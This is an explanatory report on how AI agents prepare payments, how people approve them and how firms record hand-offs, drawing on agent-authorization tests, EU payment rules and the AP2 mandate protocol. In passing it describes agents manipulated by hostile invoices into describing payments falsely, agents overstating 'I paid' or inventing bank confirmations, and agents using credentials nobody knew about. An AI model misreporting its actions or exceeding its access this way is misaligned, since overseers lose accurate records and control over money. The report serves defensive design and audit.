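In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents carry out the actions a person approves and don't carry out those the person rejects. They used a simulated online shop in which an agent can cancel orders, change addresses and exchange items. They wrote 100 cases in which the customer has to decide on an action, and ran each case twice from the same starting point, with the customer approving the action in one run and rejecting it in the other. They checked what the agent had done in the shop's records rather than relying on the agent's own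 account.

GPT-6.1-Sol completed the approved work in 96 of the 100 cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 97 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in all 100. None carried out a rejected action. The researchers tested both approvals and rejections because an agent that never acted would also get every rejection right.

The result on rejections is encouraging because the shop's tools would have worked even after the customer said no. Only the model's own behavior prevented the action. With Link, the agent also doesn't get a card if the user refuses.

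In most of the seven unfinished cases, the agent asked again about something the customer had already approved. One agent canceled the first of two orders and then asked for permission to cancel the second. Another confused the address on the customer's profile with the address on an order. At least one of the seven is hard to call a mistake, because the agent found a price difference in an exchange and asked the customer to confirm it, as Link requires when a total rises.

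Deng and colleagues ran 3,300 further tests with approvals only, and the agents completed 97.9% of them. Restating exactly which actions the customer had approved seemed to help GPT-6.1-Sol, which completed all 150 runs, up from 142. But the gain came from only three of 30 tasks, so it could be chance, and the same change didn't help Claude Haiku 5.5.

In another set of tests, the researchers put pressure on the agents, for example by making the order urgent or leaving an earlier, broader approval in the conversation. The agents still carried out none of the rejected actions in 72 runs.

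These figures don't show how often agents go wrong in everyday use, because the researchers chose risky cases and the main test involved shop orders, not bank payments. The researchers calculate that zero violations in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.7%, which would be far too high for a firm that makes thousands of payments. The pressure tests used urgency and leftover instructions, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would respond to a forged invoice designed to manipulate it.

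### Faults in the software around the model

An agent's model runs inside other software, which pauses it for approval and then resumes it. Deng and colleagues found more serious faults in that software than in the models. With Google's Agent Development Kit, they had agents propose two cancellations at once. If both approvals came back in one reply, the software carried out only one cancellation. This happened in all three tasks with every model, but never when the approvals arrived separately.

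CrewAI, another toolkit for building agents, recorded the approval but failed to resume the approved step in 336 of 672 approval runs. Rejected steps stayed blocked in all 672 rejection runs. After the researchers repaired the code that resumes paused work, the approved step resumed in all 672 approval runs. The runs repeated a small set of tasks under conditions chosen to expose faults, so the 50% failure rate doesn't apply to CrewAI in general.

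The banking tests, which used a toolkit called Agno, revealed faults that are harder to undo than the loss of an approved payment, which the customer can usually try again. In one test, the customer approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another authorized payment then went out first, so the transfer would no longer leave that reserve, but the software still sent it in all four such runs with each model. In another test, the customer withdrew an approved transfer and approved a different one. The software sent the withdrawn transfer in all four runs with each model because it acted on the stored approval before it processed the new message. The transfers were simulated, and the researchers had to adapt the procedure for two of the three models.

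These faults are a good reason to check a payment's conditions again immediately before sending it. Withdrawing approval should also cancel the stored approval, not just add a message to the conversation.

The researchers also examined public workflows built with n8n, a tool for connecting apps into automated sequences. Of the 100 they selected, 59 allowed a fair comparison between approval and rejection. Four of the 59 carried out the protected action after the person clicked "Reject". Three of these sent a customer a reply, queued a video and published a social media post without checking which answer the person had given. The fourth followed its path for rejections but then recorded the status as "Approved".

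All four workflows contained an approval step, so an inspection that checked only for that step would have passed them. A firm can catch this kind of fault by rejecting a test payment and checking whether any money left the account.

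## What must the person be shown before deciding?

The notice should let the person check the payment without having to trust the agent. For a supplier's bill such as the $2,480 hosting invoice, the notice needs eight items.

| Item | What the manager can check | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Payee and account | Whether the money is going to the right supplier, at the right account | Payment order |
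| Total with fees | Whether the amount matches the invoice, and what the transfer itself costs | Payment order and the bank's fees |
| Purpose | Whether the firm ordered this service and still uses it | Agent |
| Source document | Whether the agent copied the details correctly | The original invoice |
| Funding account | Whether the money comes from the right account and leaves enough for other bills | Payment order |
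| Deadline | Whether there is time to phone the supplier first | The original invoice |
| Whether the payment can be reversed | How much a mistake would cost | The bank, based on the payment method |
| Differences from earlier payments | Whether the account, the price or the timing has changed | The bank's payment history |

The manager needs both the invoice and the payment history because they reveal different problems. If the agent misreads the invoice and wrongly enters $2,840, the manager can spot the error by opening the invoice. If the invoice is a forgery, the payment will match it, and the manager needs the history to see that the account number is new. The notice should link to the original invoice, because the agent's summary will repeat anything the agent misread.

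The manager should also see how the deadline compares with earlier ones. If the hosting company normally allows 30 days and now wants payment in three, the manager should know that before rushing to pay.

Some payments go through too quickly for the person to change their mind after sending. The European Union's 2024 regulation on instant transfers in euros requires the money to be available in the payee's account within 10 seconds. Most people would learn more from "You can't cancel this after sending" than from the name of the payment method.

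Eight items are a lot for a routine bill, but the comparison needs only one line if nothing has changed since last month. A shopper buying a $35 book needs less, because the item, seller, full price and delivery address cover most of what can go wrong.

### Who writes the notice?

The agent can write the notice, or software outside the agent's control can generate it from the payment order, the stored instruction that the bank will carry out. This choice matters more than the notice's layout because an agent that has made a mistake will often repeat it in its own description, and an agent manipulated by hostile text may describe the payment falsely.

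Link relies heavily on the agent to inform the customer, who decides by reading the agent's description of the purchase. Stripe tells developers that the description should name the item, the seller and the reason for the purchase. It must be at least 100 characters long, which prevents a notice that just reads "book", but a language model can easily write a description of that length that is inaccurate.

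The agent also supplies any itemized list and can add a product picture. The result can look like a receipt from the shop, although the shop hasn't confirmed any of it.

Some details on the screen are more reliable than others. The amount shown is also the card's limit. If the seller accepts one of Link's digital tokens, Link itself identifies the seller. If the payment uses a one-time card number, the agent provides the seller's name and web address.

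Agent-written text is still useful, because a payment order doesn't explain why the firm owes the money. If the hosting bill rises because a colleague added a server in March, the agent may be the only one to link the increase to the server. It makes sense to show the generated fields first and the agent's explanation below them, labeled as the agent's. The explanation shouldn't be able to alter the fields or push them off the screen.

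A hand-off takes the manager to the bank's own page, which shows the stored payment. But a manager who has just read a reassuring message from the agent may approve the payment without reading that page. The agent could instead write only that a payment is waiting, so that the manager has to look at the bank's page for the details. A manager who is out of the office then couldn't tell from the message whether the payment is urgent.

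### The hosting invoice, written both ways

Suppose a fraudster sends the firm a copy of the hosting company's invoice with a different bank account on it, and a colleague updates the supplier's saved record to match. The agent then prepares the payment and writes to the manager:

> Hosting invoice 0417 for $2,480 is ready to pay. The amount is the same as last month and matches our contract. It's due on Friday, so please approve it by Wednesday.

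The agent described the amount, the contract and the due date correctly. It compared the amount with last month's bill, as the manager asked, but it didn't compare the account numbers, so the message doesn't mention them.

A notice that the bank's software generates from the payment order and the firm's payment history could look like this:

| | This payment | Last payment to this supplier |
|---|---|---|
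| Payee | Example Hosting | Example Hosting |
| Account number | Ending 7731 (changed) | Ending 2209 |
| Amount | $2,480.00 | $2,480.00 |
| Transfer fee | None | None |
| Paid from | Operating account | Operating account |
| Method | ACH | ACH |

The manager can now see that the account has changed and can phone the supplier to ask why. They should take the phone number from an old invoice, since the fraudster may have changed the one on the new invoice as well.

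The second column matters most because without it, the manager would see "ending 7731" and would have to remember last month's digits. Its data has to come from payments the bank made, because the colleague has already changed the supplier's saved record.

Generated fields help only if people can understand them. Citibank staff misread a payment screen and sent out hundreds of millions of dollars by mistake. A label such as "changed" makes a change of account number easier to notice than showing two long numbers side by side.

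### Dynamic linking

European law already requires part of this for many online payments. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (European Commission, 2018) sets out the detailed rules for "strong customer authentication", in which the payer proves their identity in at least two ways, such as with a registered phone and a fingerprint. This produces a code that the bank accepts only once. A rule known as dynamic linking ties the code to one amount and one payee.

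Suppose the office is in Ireland and the hosting invoice is for €2,480. The payment would go like this:

1. The bank shows the manager the payee and the amount.
2. The manager confirms the payment, for example with a fingerprint on their phone.
3. The confirmation produces a code that is specific to €2,480 and to that payee.
4. The bank checks that the code still fits the payment. If the amount or the payee has changed, the code is void and the manager has to confirm again.

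The bank must also protect the information on the screen from tampering throughout the process. A chat message written by the agent is unlikely to meet this requirement, so the bank needs its own display. The rule doesn't otherwise prescribe a technology. For instance, the European Banking Authority has confirmed that the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code.

Dynamic linking covers only the amount and the payee, so the bank doesn't have to show the purpose, invoice or deadline. For a batch of payments, the authentication code has to be specific to the total and the payees. As written, the rule doesn't seem to void the code if someone swaps the amounts for two suppliers in the batch, because the total and the payees stay the same.

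There are also several exemptions, which banks may use but don't have to:

- payments to suppliers on a list of trusted payees that the payer has set up at the bank
- repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee, after the first one
- online payments of up to €30, until the payer reaches a running limit
- payments that the bank's monitoring rates as low risk
- payments through dedicated business systems, if regulators are satisfied that these are at least as secure

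The last exemption matters most for agents used in offices. A firm that connects its agent through such a system can't assume that anyone will see the amount and payee before the money is sent, so it should ask its bank whether someone will. The payer must go through strong authentication to add or change an entry on the trusted list, so an agent without the payer's phone and fingerprint can't add a new supplier.

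Dynamic linking protects against changes made after the person has looked at the payment, so it would not have caught the forged hosting invoice. The fraudster's account was in the payment before the manager looked at it, and the code would have been tied to that account from the start.

### Checking the payee's name

Banks used to send a transfer to whatever account number the payer entered, even if the name on the payment was someone else's. The European Union's instant-transfer regulation now requires the payer's bank to check that the name matches the account number. Banks in the euro area have had to offer this check for free since October 9, 2025, for ordinary transfers as well as instant ones. Banks in other EU countries have until July 9, 2027.

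In the Irish version of the example, the agent enters "Example Hosting" and the account number from the forged invoice. The manager's bank asks the bank that holds the account whether the name and number match. If they almost match, the manager's bank shows the account holder's name. If they don't match, it warns that the money may go to an account the intended payee doesn't hold. The manager can still send the payment in either case.

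Unlike a comparison with earlier payments, the check also works the first time a firm pays a supplier. It doesn't show whether the firm owes the money. If the forged invoice names a company that the fraudster controls, and the agent copies both the name and the number, the check returns a match. The manager would then have to notice that the payee isn't the usual hosting company.

The bank has to run the check as soon as it has the payee's details and before it lets the payer authorize the transfer. These steps are seconds apart when a person types in the payment, but an agent may enter the details on Monday for a manager who looks at them on Wednesday. The regulation requires the bank to notify the payer but has no provision for AI agents, so it isn't clear whether a warning that reaches only the agent would count as notifying the payer. The bank should store the result with the payment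 and show it on the approval page, so that the agent can't leave it out.

If the bank fails to do the check properly and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, the bank must refund the payer. If the bank gives the warning and the payer goes ahead anyway, the bank isn't liable for the wrong account number.

Businesses can opt out of the name check when they submit several payments as a package. If an agent prepares forty payments in one file, the business has good reason to keep the check on, at least for suppliers that are new or have changed their bank details. A firm with hundreds of familiar suppliers may be tempted to opt out because some of their names will produce false alarms.

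### What the new EU payment rules would change

The EU is replacing its main payments law with the Payment Services Regulation, which keeps both protections. The final compromise text of April 2026 still requires linking the authentication to a specific amount and payee (Council of the EU, 2026). The European Banking Authority would draft new exemptions, which could depend on whether the payer is a consumer, so the current exemption for business systems may change.

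The name check would expand from euro transfers to all credit transfers, in any currency. A Swedish firm paying a supplier in kronor would then have the supplier's name checked too.

The text also prohibits payment initiation providers from changing the amount, the payee or any other feature of a transaction. These providers are licensed companies that place payment orders at a customer's bank on the customer's behalf. The instant-transfer regulation already requires them to make sure that any payee details they supply are correct. An agent that pays through such a company would therefore have a regulated firm between it and the bank.

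None of this was law yet in early November. The Council had adopted its position on October 29 by 27 votes to 0, but the European Parliament still had to vote (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The chair of Parliament's economic committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting the text without amendments, so large changes seem unlikely.

### Tying the approval to the whole payment

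Researchers are working on approvals that cover more than the amount and payee. One method computes a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of the payment changes. The person's device signs the fingerprint when they approve. Just before the money moves, the bank's software computes the fingerprint again and refuses the payment if the two differ. *Provable Compliance* uses a fingerprint for files of bank transfers, which would catch two swapped amounts even though the total stays the same.

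The designer has to decide which fields the fingerprint covers. If it covers the payment date, a one-day delay for a public holiday voids the approval, and the manager has to decide again. If it leaves out the funding account, the agent could switch to paying from the payroll account after the manager has approved the payment. For supplier payments, the payee, account number, amount, currency, funding account and invoice number seem a reasonable minimum.

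The notice and the fingerprint should come from the same stored payment. Otherwise, the manager could read the agent's description of one payment while their phone signs the fingerprint of another. The signature would be valid, but the manager would have been misled.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes a notice for agents that operate a web browser. The software uses the page's structure, not the button's label, to determine whether a click would submit something. If it would, the software builds a notice from the pending action, showing the real recipient and amount. It marks the action as higher risk if the user never named that recipient or amount, or had only asked the agent to look something up. Refusal is the default, but a single tap is enough to approve the action if everything in it comes from the user's instruction.

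Comparing the payment with the person's instruction works well for "send Maria $50". It works less well for invoices, because a manager who writes "pay the hosting bill" hasn't named an amount, and the software might mark every bill as higher risk. A firm could instead have the software compare the payment with the contract and earlier payments, and show the warning only for meaningful differences.

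*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports a test in which 15 language models, and no people, acted as approvers. Generating the notice from the actual action raised the share of bad requests caught from 30% to 98%, though the models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled bad ones. A busy manager may well gain less, because the notice helps only those who read it.

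A notice can describe one payment accurately and still leave out what the person needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action.

Payments that each look ordinary can add up to an unusual total. Suppose the agent queues three payments to the hosting company in one month, for $2,480, $2,480 and $1,240. Each has an invoice and goes to the usual account. A running total on the third notice would show $6,200 for a supplier that normally costs $2,480 a month.

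## How is a hand-off recorded so that it is not taken for an agent's payment?

A hand-off record has to show that the agent prepared the payment, that a person sent it, and when the bank carried it out. Many logs show only that a tool ran without an error. When the office agent queues the $2,480 hosting invoice, its log might read "hosting payment, $2,480, success". At that point the bank has accepted a request, but no money has moved.

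A bookkeeper may mistake this entry for a completed payment and close the bill. Nobody then reminds the manager to release the money, and the supplier goes unpaid. Even if the manager releases it two days later, the budget will have shown the money as spent too early, and someone may have put off another purchase unnecessarily.

The log can also name the agent as the sender of a payment that the manager sent. If the transfer is wrong, the firm will look for a fault in the agent and may never ask what the manager checked. If the log shows 200 correct "agent payments", the firm may decide to let the agent pay on its own, although a person checked all 200 and perhaps stopped several others.

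Mislabeled hand-offs would also distort statistics on what agents do. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools for agents. About 36% of the tools, accounting for 65% of the downloads, let an agent change something outside itself rather than only read or reason. Downloads don't show how often agents use a tool, or whether a person has to finish the job. Figures on actual payments would have to come from firms' and banks' logs, and every hand-off logged as an agent's payment would inflate them.

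### What to record

| Field | What it holds | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Preparer | The agent's own ID | The bank, from the agent's token |
| Approver | The person who decided | The bank, from that person's login |
| Executor | Whoever sent the payment order | The bank, from the credential used |
| Times | When each event happened | The system where it happened |
| Order shown | A copy of the payment the person saw, and its digest | The bank's approval page |
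| Notice | The channel (email, app, phone) and the recipient | The messaging service |
| Decision and edits | Yes, no or no answer; the old and new value of any field the person changed; the reason | The approval page, with the reason from the person |
| Bank reference | The ID of the transaction | The bank |

The record of a hand-off needs separate fields for the approver and the executor, even though one person is both. A log with a single field, "authorized by: office manager", would look the same if the agent had paid after getting approval. Payments scheduled through Dakota also need the distinction, because software sends them. Dakota's record of each executed payment includes the IDs of the signed mandate that covered it and the resulting wallet transaction.

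The software that pauses an agent for approval may not record who answered. In the Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a person answers in an approval app, which holds the credentials and signals the paused program to continue. The program's history may therefore show only that the app replied, so AWS advises firms to also keep the app's log, with the reviewer's identity and reasons. It also recommends logging when the notice was sent, when the answer came back and whether the request went to someone else.

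Shared logins cause a similar problem. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that shared service accounts can weaken the audit trail, and suggests asking whether each agent has its own user ID. *Core concepts*, the guide to the small open-source wallet agent-wallet, describes a good way to fill in the preparer field, which is to take the agent's ID from a verified token and ignore any name the agent gives itself. None of this helps if the agent clicks "approve" in a browser where the manager is still logged in, because the bank will then record the manager as the executor of the agent's payment.

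The agent shouldn't fill in the approver field either. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented case in which a firm says a person approves every email its agent sends outside. For one email, the agent has logged a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no permission on file. Zhao concludes that this email disproves the firm's claim, provided the server's log is complete. Similarly, if the manager types "yes, pay it" in the chat, the agent can save that as a note, but the approver field should stay empty until the bank has a decision on file.

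Zhao also points out a gap in a draft internet standard for agent permissions, whose minimum log must include the action the agent requested but need not include details such as the recipient. A payment log that recorded only "send money", without a payee or an amount, would be nearly useless.

The digest, a digital fingerprint of the payment, can confirm that a saved copy is the one the manager saw. Nobody can reconstruct the payment from the digest, so the firm also has to keep the copy. AWS recommends storing the reviewer's material before the notice goes out. The firm then doesn't have to rebuild the screen months later from data that may have changed.

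Times from different systems may disagree by seconds or more, so it helps to number the entries as well. *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a common event format for purchases by agents that doesn't depend on synchronized clocks. The format has eight event types, including authorization and settlement, but none for an agent handing a payment to a person. A firm that adopted it would have to add one, or it would record its hand-offs under an existing label such as "authorization".

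### "Handed off" and "paid" are different states

| State | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared | The agent has entered the payment | The bank's request ID |
| Handed off | A person who can send the payment has received notice of it | The messaging service's delivery record |
| Released | The person has told the bank to pay | The bank's record of the approval |
| Paid | The money has left the firm's account | The bank's transaction record or statement |
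| Declined | The person has refused | The person's answer |
| Expired | Nobody answered by the deadline | The deadline, with no answer on file |
| Paid another way | Someone paid the bill without using the prepared payment | A matching line on a bank or card statement |
| Failed | The bank blocked, canceled or reversed the payment | The bank's status |

A record should change to "paid" only when there is evidence from the bank or card company. A report from the agent isn't enough, and neither is a "done" message from the manager. The manager may have saved the payment without approving it, or the bank may have blocked it afterwards.

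A small drawback of this rule is that a bill can look unpaid for a day after the manager has dealt with it, so a separate "released" state is useful. The budget can show the $2,480 as committed from the hand-off and as spent once the bank has paid it.

"Paid" means only that the money has left the firm, because the firm's bank may not know whether the supplier has credited the payment to the right invoice. If the bank later reverses the transfer, the firm should add an entry that reopens the bill and leave the earlier entries in place.

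If an agent fills a basket with a $35 book and the shopper pays at the checkout, the agent's record should also stay at "handed off" until the charge appears on the card account. A confirmation email shows that the shop took the order, but some shops don't charge the card until they ship.

### The hosting invoice, entry by entry

Suppose the invoice is due on Friday and the agent queues the payment on Tuesday. The hosting company then issues an $80 credit for an outage. In this example, the bank lets the person who releases a payment edit it first, so the manager, who knows about the credit, corrects the amount before paying.

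| No. | Time | Event | Source of the entry | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tue 09:02 | The agent queues $2,480.00 to Example Hosting for invoice 0417 | Bank | Prepared |
| 2 | Tue 09:03 | The manager receives an email notice | Messaging service | Handed off |
| 3 | Wed 14:10 | The manager opens the payment, which shows $2,480.00 (digest 7c1e) | Bank | Handed off |
| 4 | Wed 14:16 | The manager changes the amount to $2,400.00 (digest b93a) and gives the reason: "$80 credit for outage" | Bank | Handed off |
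| 5 | Wed 14:17 | The manager approves and sends $2,400.00 (digest b93a) | Bank | Released |
| 6 | Thu 08:30 | The bank debits $2,400.00 and gives a transaction reference | Bank | Paid |
| 7 | Thu 09:00 | The accounting software matches the debit and the credit to invoice 0417 and closes the bill | Accounting software | Paid |

The finished record lists the agent as preparer and the manager as both approver and executor. It shows $2,480 as the amount prepared and $2,400 as the amount paid.

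Without entry 4, nobody could explain the $80 difference later. A bookkeeper might think the firm had underpaid, and the agent might prepare another payment for the missing $80. The entry also shows that the approval in entry 5 applies to the corrected payment, because the two digests match.

Some banks may not let the approver edit a payment, in which case the manager has to reject the agent's version and enter a new one. Mercury's *Create an ACH payment that requires admin approval* lists four statuses for a queued payment: pending approval, approved, rejected and canceled. None of them means "corrected". An agent that checks its request would see "rejected" and might conclude that the manager had refused to pay the bill, when the supplier's money was already on its way. The firm's record therefore needs to link the rejected request to the payment that replaced it. Since the manager prepared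 the new payment, a firm that requires a second person's approval needs somebody else to release it.

### When the person doesn't send the prepared payment

The manager may decline the payment, never answer, or pay the bill some other way. In each case, the firm can compare its record with the bank statement to find out whether money moved.

| What happened | What the record shows | What the statement should show | How to close it |
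|---|---|---|---|
| The manager declined | A refusal and a reason, with no executor | No payment for this invoice | Close the request, and keep the bill open unless the firm doesn't owe it |
| The manager never answered | No approver and no executor | No payment for this invoice | Cancel the request, then ask again or ask the manager's deputy |
| The manager paid another way | A request that nobody released | A payment without the request's ID | Link that payment to the invoice, and cancel the request |

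Refusing a payment doesn't settle whether the firm owes the money. If the manager declined because the account number was wrong, the hosting company still needs its $2,480. The firm should also check that no payment went out after the refusal, since some of the workflows that Deng and colleagues examined went ahead after a "no". A bank transfer can take a day or more to show up, so if that evening's statement shows no payment, that is only weak evidence that none was sent.

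The firm should not record an unanswered request as a refusal, because nobody made a decision. Link's "expired" status would be too vague, because it can also mean that the person approved and the agent never paid. The firm should cancel the old request before asking again, so that the manager and the deputy can't both pay.

A payment made another way is the hardest to match. If the manager phones the hosting company and pays with the company card, for example, the bank statement may show only the monthly card bill, so the firm has to check the card statement as well. Nacha sets the rules for ordinary US bank transfers, and its *Transaction Status API* specification (2024) lets a firm look up one of these transfers by an ID that the sender chose. The ID should have no more than 11 characters. If there is no ID, the firm can search by other payment details.

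Matching a payment by amount alone is unreliable, because the hosting bill is the same most months and last month's payment would match too. The date and invoice number usually identify the right payment. If two payments still match, a person should choose between them.

The firm has to compare the record and the statement in both directions. Checking the record against the statement can reveal an entry marked "paid" that has no payment behind it, and checking the statement against the record can reveal a payment with no entry. Zhao connects this to a distinction in auditing standards between occurrence (every event in the record happened) and completeness (the record includes every event that happened). The second check is especially important with agents because it can reveal a payment that the agent sent with a credential nobody knew it had.

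But a statement usually doesn't show who pressed "send", so the firm needs the bank's log of user actions. Mercury's record of an approval request, for example, includes who has reviewed it.

### What to tell the agent afterwards

Once the matter is closed, the agent needs the outcome in a form it can't easily misread. For the hosting invoice, software could give it these facts:

- state: paid
- executor: office manager
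- amount prepared: $2,480
- amount paid: $2,400
- reason for the difference: $80 credit
- amount still owed: none
- next step: none

If a colleague asks about the bill, the agent can then answer, "The office manager paid the hosting company $2,400." Without those facts, it knows only that its own request succeeded, and it may well answer, "I paid the hosting bill." Until it learns the outcome, it should say only that it prepared the payment and doesn't know whether anyone has sent it.

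Having software write that sentence directly from the record would be safer still. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), written by the UK's audit regulator for audit firms that build AI tools, warns that a model coordinating several components may invent conclusions and attribute them to those components. For example, a model could produce the sentence "The bank confirmed the payment" in this way.

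The agent may also come across the same invoice again next week and not remember it, so it should look up the invoice number before preparing a payment. Mercury's *List send money approval requests* describes a tool that lists queued payments by account and status, which lets the agent see whether one is already waiting. That list wouldn't include a bill the manager paid by card, so the agent should check the firm's own record first.

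As with approval requests, the agent can send a reminder after a missed deadline but should wait for instructions after a refusal. It should also know why the manager refused. If the account number was wrong, the agent must not take a new one from the same email. After a failed payment, it should pass on the bank's reason and let the manager decide whether to try again, because a second attempt could pay the supplier twice.

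The agent can have permission to read the record and add notes, but not to change its state. Otherwise an agent could mistakenly mark the invoice as paid, and the firm's log would be misleading again.

### Tamper-evident logs

Someone might want to change the log later, for instance to hide that they approved a bad payment. A tamper-evident log makes this harder because each entry contains a digest of the one before it. In the version *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each row also has a number and its own digest.

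If someone changes entry 4 of the hosting log from $2,400 back to $2,480, its digest changes too and no longer matches the copy stored in entry 5. A program that recalculates the digests from the beginning will stop at that point and report the break. It will also detect an entry missing from the middle of the log.

A person with full control of the database could change entry 4 and recalculate everything after it. According to *aiAuthZ*, only a copy of the latest digest kept elsewhere would reveal this. A small firm could email that digest to its outside accountant every evening. agent-wallet can optionally sign each entry, so that anyone rewriting the log also needs the signing key. The signature adds little if the same administrator holds the key. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the company that runs such a log.

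The digests show that nobody has altered an entry since it was logged, but not that the entry was true. If the agent writes "manager paid $2,480" when the manager did nothing, the log will preserve the false entry. The log also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, because the missing entry leaves no gap in the numbering. The bank statement can expose both problems, and the firm can't edit the bank's copy.

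Payment logs also contain people's bank details, which a firm may have to delete. *aiAuthZ* makes the encrypted details unreadable but keeps their digests, so the chain can still be verified.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. According to Zhao, this requirement applies from December 2, 2027 for one group of systems and from August 2, 2028 for the other. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the law doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection for the logs. It isn't clear that an agent preparing supplier payments counts as high-risk. For a small firm, regularly matching the log against the bank statement is probably more useful than a chain of digests, and should come first.

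### What counts as evidence of a review?

Entry 5 shows that the manager approved the payment, but not that they checked it. The PCAOB, which regulates audits of US public companies, warns in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review is effective.

In the alert, the PCAOB tells auditors to look for the steps the reviewer took to find and investigate differences, the conclusions they reached and any corrections they made. Auditors should also consider whether the reviewer had the authority and skill for the job, and whether the reports they relied on were complete and accurate. In the PCAOB's example, the head of accounts at each branch compares expenses with last year's figures and the forecast. The auditor obtains the same information, repeats some of the comparisons and checks whether the same differences stand out.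 An auditor can't conclude that a review works merely because no errors have turned up.

The PCAOB was writing about reviews of summary figures, but its reasoning also applies well to single payments. Entry 4 is the best evidence in the hosting log because the manager found a difference, explained it and corrected the amount. Most payments contain no error, so an equally careful review of them leaves no such evidence. For those payments, the firm can keep the comparison the manager saw, a record that the manager opened the invoice and a note of any call to the supplier. Opening an invoice doesn't prove that anyone read it, and managers would probably just type "ok" in a compulsory comment box. A second person could occasionally repeat the check on a sample of approved payments.

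If the manager relied on a "changed" label next to the account number, the firm also needs evidence that the label works. It can queue a test payment with an altered account number and save the result.

*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), from COSO, a committee of five accounting and auditing organizations, applies the same thinking to AI. For controls over financial reporting, it distinguishes between a manager who relies on the AI's output and one who repeats the work. For example, if an AI tool matches accounting entries to their supporting documents, a manager who approves the entries from its output alone is relying on it, unlike a manager who repeats the match for some or all of the entries and documents the review.

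By analogy, a manager who approves the hosting payment after reading only the agent's note is relying on the agent. COSO would then want the firm to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose any sample, and show how it resolved exceptions. A manager who compares the payment with the invoice needs less evidence about the AI. In either case, the documentation should show what was evaluated, who approved it and when it changed. COSO also warns against so much paperwork that the AI no longer saves any effort.

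In its guidance for auditors who use AI in their own work, the FRC similarly says that reviewing an AI-written summary may involve reading the source material and confirming that the key information is right. For a payment, the source material is the invoice and the bank's payment history.

COSO's document is guidance, not law, and the rules for auditors are still changing. According to CalCPA, the California accountants' association, the PCAOB asked in 2026 for comments on how to update its standards for AI and is setting up a process for answering auditors' questions about new uses of AI. Before the agent starts work, a firm that expects an audit should ask its auditor which of these records to keep, because the firm can't recreate the manager's screen afterwards.

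## What do the records prove when a payment is disputed?

A firm can settle internal disputes with its own log, but a bank or shop has little reason to trust a log that the customer could have edited. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is the most developed scheme for producing evidence that everyone involved in a purchase can check. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what a user has allowed an agent to buy or pay. Anyone can check the signature to confirm which key made it and that nobody has changed the statement since.

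### Two mandates and two receipts

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two mandates for each purchase. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Each mandate can be closed, which authorizes one exact purchase, or open, which contains limits that the user signs before the agent has chosen a purchase.

| | Checkout Mandate | Payment Mandate |
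|---|---|---|
| Limits in the open form | Merchants; items and quantities | Amount; total budget; payees; cards or accounts; dates; how often the agent may pay |
| Contents of the closed form | The checkout, signed by the merchant | Payee, amount, card or account, and a digest of the checkout |
| Who checks it | Merchant | Wallet provider, card network, merchant's payment processor |
| Receipt | The merchant's yes or no, with any order number | The payment processor's yes or no, with a payment ID |

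In the example in AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, the merchant signs a checkout for a pair of gold sneakers that lists a women's size 9, a price of $199, standard shipping and 30-day returns. Both closed mandates contain a digest of that checkout, so nobody can attach them to a different purchase. If the merchant later denied that it had offered returns, the customer could point to the merchant's signature on the checkout.

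Each receipt contains a digest of the mandate it responds to. A successful Checkout Receipt shows that the merchant accepted the order, but not that the shoes arrived.

### When the user is present

AP2's *Flow Examples* describes a purchase in which the user approves the final checkout:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the checkout.
2. The agent picks one of the payment methods in the user's wallet and drafts the two closed mandates.
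3. A "trusted surface" shows them to the user. This is a screen run by ordinary code, without a language model.
4. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant.
7. The merchant compares the mandate with the current cart and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout.
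8. The merchant and the payment processor issue their receipts.

This is approve-then-pay, because the agent still has to collect the token and take it to the merchant after the user approves. AP2's specification notes that an ordinary online checkout can often replace these steps, since the user is approving the exact purchase anyway. That would be a hand-off, with the user dealing directly with the merchant. The evidence would then be the usual order confirmation and card record.

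### When the user is away

If the user wants the agent to buy the sneakers later, the trusted surface shows the user open mandates instead. In this example, the mandates allow one pair of that model and size from one merchant. AP2's *Payment Mandate* sets the maximum at $200 and lets the permission expire after an hour. The mandates also name the agent's key, so that another program can't use them.

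The user signs the open mandates and leaves, which gives the agent a standing authority that may last only an hour. Once the agent has a signed checkout for $199, it fills in the closed mandates, signs them itself, and presents them with the user's open mandates. The wallet provider checks the payment against the payment limits, and the merchant checks the cart against the shopping limits.

If the merchant or wallet provider can't tell whether a purchase meets a limit, it returns an error, and the user has to approve the exact purchase.

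AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate a second time unless the first attempt failed or the mandate allows repeat payments. A faulty agent might break that rule, so the wallet provider should keep its own count, which it also needs to enforce a total budget.

### The first version, and the move to FIDO

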